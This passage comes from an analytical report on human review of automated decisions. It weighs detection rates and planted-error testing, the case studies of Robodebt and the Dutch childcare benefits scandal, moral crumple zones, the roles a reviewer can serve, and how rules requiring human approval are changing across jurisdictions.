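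Evidence about people is less clear. In the tumour-cell study, experts under time pressure dropped correct answers to follow wrong advice about as often as other experts, in roughly 7% of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth. A few extra seconds may not help much if a reviewer has already decided to trust the AI.

### Rotation and planted errors

Rotating reviewers between tasks could reduce boredom and keep their skills in use, but the evidence is indirect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetitive work and could not see whether their corrections made any difference. Filters that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and they valued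 being able to share cases with each other. Neither change convinced them that their work mattered. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that people who supervise AI regularly do the work without it, as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. This is easy to try and could show whether skills are fading. If the Norwegian results are typical, a few months of using AI may do little damage to skills, so an occasional day of unaided work might be enough, but this is untested.

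Planted errors are the most useful of these measures because they let an organisation estimate *d*. If it also counts how often reviewers overturn outputs that it knows to be correct, it can estimate *f* and work out whether review helps. Planting errors might also make reviewers more vigilant, since people are better at finding things that appear more often. The main danger is planting only obvious errors. The *EduPanel* experiment shows that reviewers catch large errors more easily than small ones, so a bank that plants only absurd recommendations will overestimate how well its officers catch errors.

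The bank would also need a fairly large test. If an officer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. With *f* at 0.03, the break-even could be from about 5% to 10%. With 400 planted errors and the same success rate, the range for *d* would narrow to about 35–45%, and the break-even to roughly 6–8%. If the software were wrong in 7% of cases, the bank still couldn't be sure that its officers were reducing the number of mistakes.

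## Why regulators favour human approval, and how far the trend goes

Human reviewers often miss a machine's errors, yet legislators keep requiring human review. Accuracy is only one of their reasons. Someone who approves a decision can also answer for it, listen to the person it affects and depart from a rule that doesn't fit the case. Other reasons are more practical, such as public opinion and how easy a human-review requirement is to write. Some of these reasons support only a review after the decision, or a named manager who never sees the individual file, rather than approval beforehand.

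### Someone to answer for the decision

If software alone refuses a loan, the applicant may struggle to find anyone responsible, because the bank can blame the software company and the company can blame the bank's data. If an officer signs the refusal, the applicant or a court can ask that officer to justify it, and an officer who expects to be asked has a reason to read the file. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls this logic intuitive: if a machine errs, a person should be there to intervene, correct its course and "absorb the responsibility".

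But the officer may have had no way to discover the mistake. *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, proposes four conditions for treating someone as in control: access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene. Silva Urdaneta adds that if the officer lacked control, liability should not pass automatically to the bank or the software company, and a court should find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

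A law can also hold someone accountable without requiring them to approve each decision. Britain does this for driverless cars, and financial supervisors want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person or company, but a weaker reason to require human approval of every decision.

### A chance to be heard

SCHUFA scores applicants on the assumption that they will behave as similar people have behaved. Someone about to lose a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to consider their situation and hear their side. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. This argument for human review does not depend on the reviewer's accuracy, because applicants get a chance to explain even if an official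 upholds the refusal.

However, a person can approve a decision without hearing from anyone it affects. Uber could not show that its reviewers in Krakow had contacted three of the drivers whose accounts they closed. Suppose one bank let software refuse applicants at once, then gave each of them ten minutes with an officer who could reverse the refusal. It would arguably treat them with more respect than a bank whose officers signed refusals without speaking to applicants. The timing of the hearing matters most when a decision does immediate damage. A tenant who loses housing support may fall behind on the rent before a later hearing, so the hearing should come first.

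### Cases the rules did not foresee

Green describes a conflict that judges, social workers and benefits officials faced long before AI. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. Suppose a council stops housing support for anyone away from home for more than 13 weeks, and a tenant has spent 14 weeks beside a sick child's hospital bed. Software that applies the rule will stop the payments, though an official with discretion might continue them.

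That argument is strongest against software with fixed rules. A current language model could read the tenant's letter and recognise that the case is unusual, although the council would need evidence that it did so reliably. An official with discretion can also make exceptions for tenants they like and refuse them to others. Green notes that governments often restrict officials' discretion for this reason.

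Having someone approve every case is also an expensive way to find a few unusual ones. The council could send unusual cases to officials who have time to consider them, and automate the rest. It would still need to check some apparently ordinary files. The loan applicant with two part-time jobs, for example, seemed ordinary because the bank's software had recorded only one salary.

### Public worry and existing law

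The ICO cites a 2024 government survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. An elected government has good reason to take this concern seriously. People may avoid a public service they don't trust, even if it is accurate.

But the figure measures worry, not support for a particular arrangement. Some of those people might be satisfied with a right to appeal, or with evidence that the software makes fewer mistakes than staff. In separate research for the ICO on recruitment, participants considered meaningful human oversight important but had a limited understanding of how automated decisions work. Parliament loosened Britain's restriction in 2025 despite public worry.

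Human approval also fits existing law. Professional regulators can discipline a doctor, and negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Tribunals review decisions, but may not be able to review the automated steps that lead to them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that Australian law generally limits review to a "final or operative and determinative" outcome. An algorithm there assigns unemployed people to different employment services. The assignment affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments, but they can't challenge it before a tribunal.

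If an official makes the final decision, the tribunal has something to review without any change in the law. The alternative is to broaden the legal meaning of "decision", which Carney favours for the employment tool but not for every use of an algorithm. It is difficult to settle which uses should count, so human approval may be a sensible interim measure, but it is less convincing as a permanent way to avoid updating the law.

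### Cheap to write, and cautious

A legislator can require human review in one sentence. Setting an accuracy standard would mean choosing an acceptable error rate, deciding how to measure it and paying for inspectors. Green observes that human review also looks like a compromise between people who want the efficiency of algorithms and people who fear them. These advantages do more to explain why human review is popular than to justify it. The legislator saves money, but the organisation using the algorithm has to hire competent reviewers or falsely claim to have them.

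A better reason to require human approval is that nobody knows how often a new system will fail in real use. People can approve its outputs until there is enough evidence to trust it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. One described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant checking. Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives AI should match the safeguards around it, because too much authority creates risk and too little causes needless delay.

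Utah's first prescription pilot follows the same logic by requiring a doctor's approval only in its first stage. Many legal rules have no such end point. Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance, sets no error rate at which a bank could stop involving its credit officers. An organisation also learns little from the early approvals unless it records what the reviewers changed and whether the changes were right.

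### Robodebt: debts without a human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a strong argument for keeping people involved. Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Robodebt's software checked those reports against tax records to find people who had received too much. The tax records gave annual income, so the software divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. If the average did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

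Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job. They claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported that they had earned nothing. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 for someone with no income but only A$100 for someone earning A$1,000, the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights. The person then receives a demand for A$5,200, although they owe nothing.

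Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes. Carney points out that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption that claimants had stable incomes. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. To challenge a debt, people needed payslips from the period, and many could not produce them (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*).

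Compliance officers had investigated discrepancies and contacted the people concerned. In Robodebt's online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them, according to the official inquiry, quoted by Murray and colleagues. Automation let the scheme raise about 20,000 debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year when staff did the work.

The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but Murray and colleagues put its net cost at about A$565 million. Some people took out loans or spent their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe.

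The Robodebt scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

### Would human approval have stopped it?

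A right of appeal did not stop the Robodebt scheme. Carney reports that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal that could review it. Tribunal members found the fault and ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, but they could correct only the case in front of them. The government appealed none of these rulings. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that invalidated the whole scheme, and the Royal Commission found that the government had deliberately avoided this.

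Prior approval might have helped if officers had asked for payslips, which would have shown that the A$5,200 debt did not exist. An officer who checked only the division by 26 would have approved the debt.

Officers would have protected claimants by slowing the scheme down, even if they had noticed nothing wrong. At 20,000 debts a year, staff would have needed almost 40 years to raise 794,000. The government could have hired more people, but their salaries would have reduced the savings that made the scheme attractive.

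Still, the method itself was unlawful, and the best time to discover that was before the government sent any debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several about legal advice. One would require new policy proposals to state whether they need a change in the law. For automated decisions, the commission wanted a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and algorithms open to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving an official body the power to audit these systems.

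In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarises the commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is a fair account of what the commission thought had gone wrong. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission wanted systems designed with "human agency" at their centre, and Carney notes that it favoured a human final decision in some social security cases. But its two recommendations on automated decisions rely on review, publicity and audit, and do not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect.

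Australia has since moved slowly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised unlawful automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments. In December 2025 the employment department promised that public servants would again be involved in every decision to penalise people on those payments. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but Carney was not optimistic about it because it gave too little detail.

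### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not prevent severe harm to families in the Netherlands. In 2013, the tax authorities, who paid childcare benefits, introduced a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model took into account whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave higher scores to those who did not. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand.

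These officials could see that a family had a high risk score but not what had produced it, so they did not know that nationality had contributed. An official who knew only the score might easily take a small mistake as confirmation of fraud. The rules also encouraged harshness. A missing signature or a late payment to a nursery could lead the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, which might be tens of thousands of euros.

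Officials also had little incentive to clear people. The tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to show that their fraud detection paid for itself. Even a reviewer with time, training and authority might do little good in an organisation that needs to find fraud.

Some steps involved no human judgement. The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family. If they labelled parents as fraudsters and demanded more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, an official was in the loop for the fraud label but not for the suspension.

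Carney would not let individuals appeal merely because an algorithm had selected them for investigation, since a human investigator also has to choose which cases to examine first. This is reasonable if selection leads only to an investigation, but in the Dutch system selection also stopped a family's income.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what the model did. In July 2017 the tax authorities told the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 they conceded that their answers had been wrong or incomplete, according to the AP's report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The AP concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

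The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Amnesty International attributes the harm partly to the model and partly to strict laws and officials' refusal to explain decisions. The case is good evidence that a reviewer's presence does not make a process safe if the reviewer can't see the reasons for a score and the organisation has little interest in finding its own mistakes. Because the harm had several causes, the case is poor evidence about how often human reviewers fail.

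### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person working alongside it can take the moral and legal blame, even though they had limited control over what it did. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the relevant water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

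The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but they acted on misleading information in a control room that other people had designed. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment.

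This driver bears some blame, since watching the road was the job. But a company that relies on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours can foresee the loss of attention that Htin describes. Htin also describes social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

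Reviewers do not always take the blame. The Dutch scandal brought down a cabinet, and the Robodebt inquiry, which wrote of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", traced the failures to ministers and senior officials. Case officers did not sign individual Robodebt debts, which may have made it easier to see who was responsible at the top, although establishing this still took years and a public inquiry. If 500 officials had each signed some 1,600 notices, ministers could have blamed staff for not checking them.

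### Saying what the person is for

*Humans in the loop*, a 2023 law review article by the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, proposes that legislators respond by specifying the reviewer's job. It criticises what it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to do what algorithms do badly and expect to get the strengths of both. But the person may work differently beside the machine, for example because of automation bias.

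Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine roles that a person might have:

- Corrective: fix errors, bias, or outputs that do not suit the situation.
- Resilience: keep things working, or stop them safely, when the system fails.
- Justificatory: give reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
- Dignitary: ensure that the person affected is more than an entry in a database.
- Accountability: answer for the outcome.
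- Stand-in: represent human values, or show that the organisation has done something about a concern.
- Friction: slow the process down.
- "Warm body": preserve a human job.
- Interface: help people to deal with the system.

Each role needs different support. A credit officer who is there to correct errors needs the payslips and enough time to read them. One who is there to give applicants a hearing needs to speak to them. If the officer is there to add friction, a delay may be enough, and even an inattentive officer provides that. An officer who has to answer for the outcome but lacks the means to correct it is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

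Roles can also conflict, because an officer who spends longer with each applicant has less time to search files for errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want legislators to clarify the person's role, consider the context and regulate the whole system, including its interface, the reviewers' training and their organisation. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Htin cites American railway rules that require training on the limits of automatic train control. Htin also suggests that judges record their own reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score, and reconsider if the two disagree.

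This is good advice, but following it would remove part of human review's political appeal. Legislators who disagree about its purpose can all vote for a vague requirement, but they would find it harder to agree on a law stating that the officer is there mainly to slow the bank down. A precise law would also be easier to test, since an inspector who knows that the officer's job is to correct errors can count how many the officer corrects.

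### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is one of the broadest national AI laws outside the EU. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, loan assessment and public services. Companies that provide these systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them, but the act does not generally require someone to approve each output. Companies must also manage risks, explain results where technically possible and keep records. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. A separate privacy rule, in force since March 2024, lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation.

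The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its Framework Convention requires states that join to ensure adequate oversight of AI, adapted to the context and the risk. If a system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must have effective procedural safeguards. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. States can therefore choose to provide this protection through review on request. They also have considerable freedom over how to apply the convention to private companies, and can exclude national security.

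### Has human approval become more common?

The table compares these rules with the cases in earlier sections. It gives the minimum a person must do, so a company may choose to do more.

| Rule or policy | What a person must do | Change since the start of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Take a real part before the decision, or review on request if an exception applies | Stricter enforcement, but a proposal to loosen the text |
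| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor, with the power to intervene; two people must confirm most biometric matches | New duties, postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Britain, UK GDPR | Review most automated decisions on request | Looser |
| Colorado, ADMT act | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | New from 2027, but weaker than the 2024 act it replaced |
| California, ADMT rules | Hear appeals in some cases, if software decides alone and people can't opt out | New from 2027 |
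| US states, health insurance | Approve refusals on medical grounds, in the stricter states | Tighter |
| Utah, prescription pilots | Approve at first, then review afterwards, then check samples | Looser |
| US weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgement, which may end at launch | No published change, but a revision is overdue |
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons | Exercise judgement and control suited to the context (not binding) | Weaker than earlier drafts |
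| US and China, nuclear weapons | Make the decision to use them | New political commitment |
| California, driverless cars | Approve nothing in ordinary driving; remote staff must respond in emergencies | More duties on companies, but no approval of manoeuvres |
| AI agents in British finance | No general requirement to approve actions | No AI-specific rule |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | New since January 2026 |
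| Council of Europe convention | Provide oversight, in a form each state can choose | New, for states that join |

Laws that mention a human role have clearly become more common, but laws that require human approval before a decision have spread much less. The clearest growth in approval requirements is in American health insurance. The EU AI Act's two-person check and the US and Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons also reserve decisions for people, but both are narrow.

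However, Britain and Utah have moved away from prior approval, UN negotiators have dropped the provision that came closest to requiring it, and the European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. The FDA had already let software screen for eye disease without a clinician in 2018.

Most of the newer duties require only that a person review decisions on request or supervise the system. They may still protect people well, but they are not evidence that regulators increasingly want a person to approve each decision.

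Enforcement can also become stricter while lawmakers consider loosening the rules. The Dutch authority fined Uber under Article 22 nine months after the Commission proposed loosening that article. The authority was applying the current law to past conduct, while the proposal would change what companies may do in future.

The reasons for requiring human approval seem stronger in some fields than in others. In health insurance, existing law, public worry and doctors' own interests all support the requirement. In driverless cars and missile defence, where a human operator often cannot respond in time, the arguments for hearing the person affected or considering an unusual case hardly apply to individual actions.

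The table can't measure the trend precisely because it lists prominent cases rather than a random sample, and one row covers a dozen state laws while another covers a pilot with a few thousand requests. Several of the rules have not taken effect, so they have had little chance to change what reviewers do. A stricter rule also doesn't always lead to more careful review. Washington has one of the strictest rules in the table, but if its insurers hired too few clinicians to read patients' histories, their reviews would not be much better than Cigna's.
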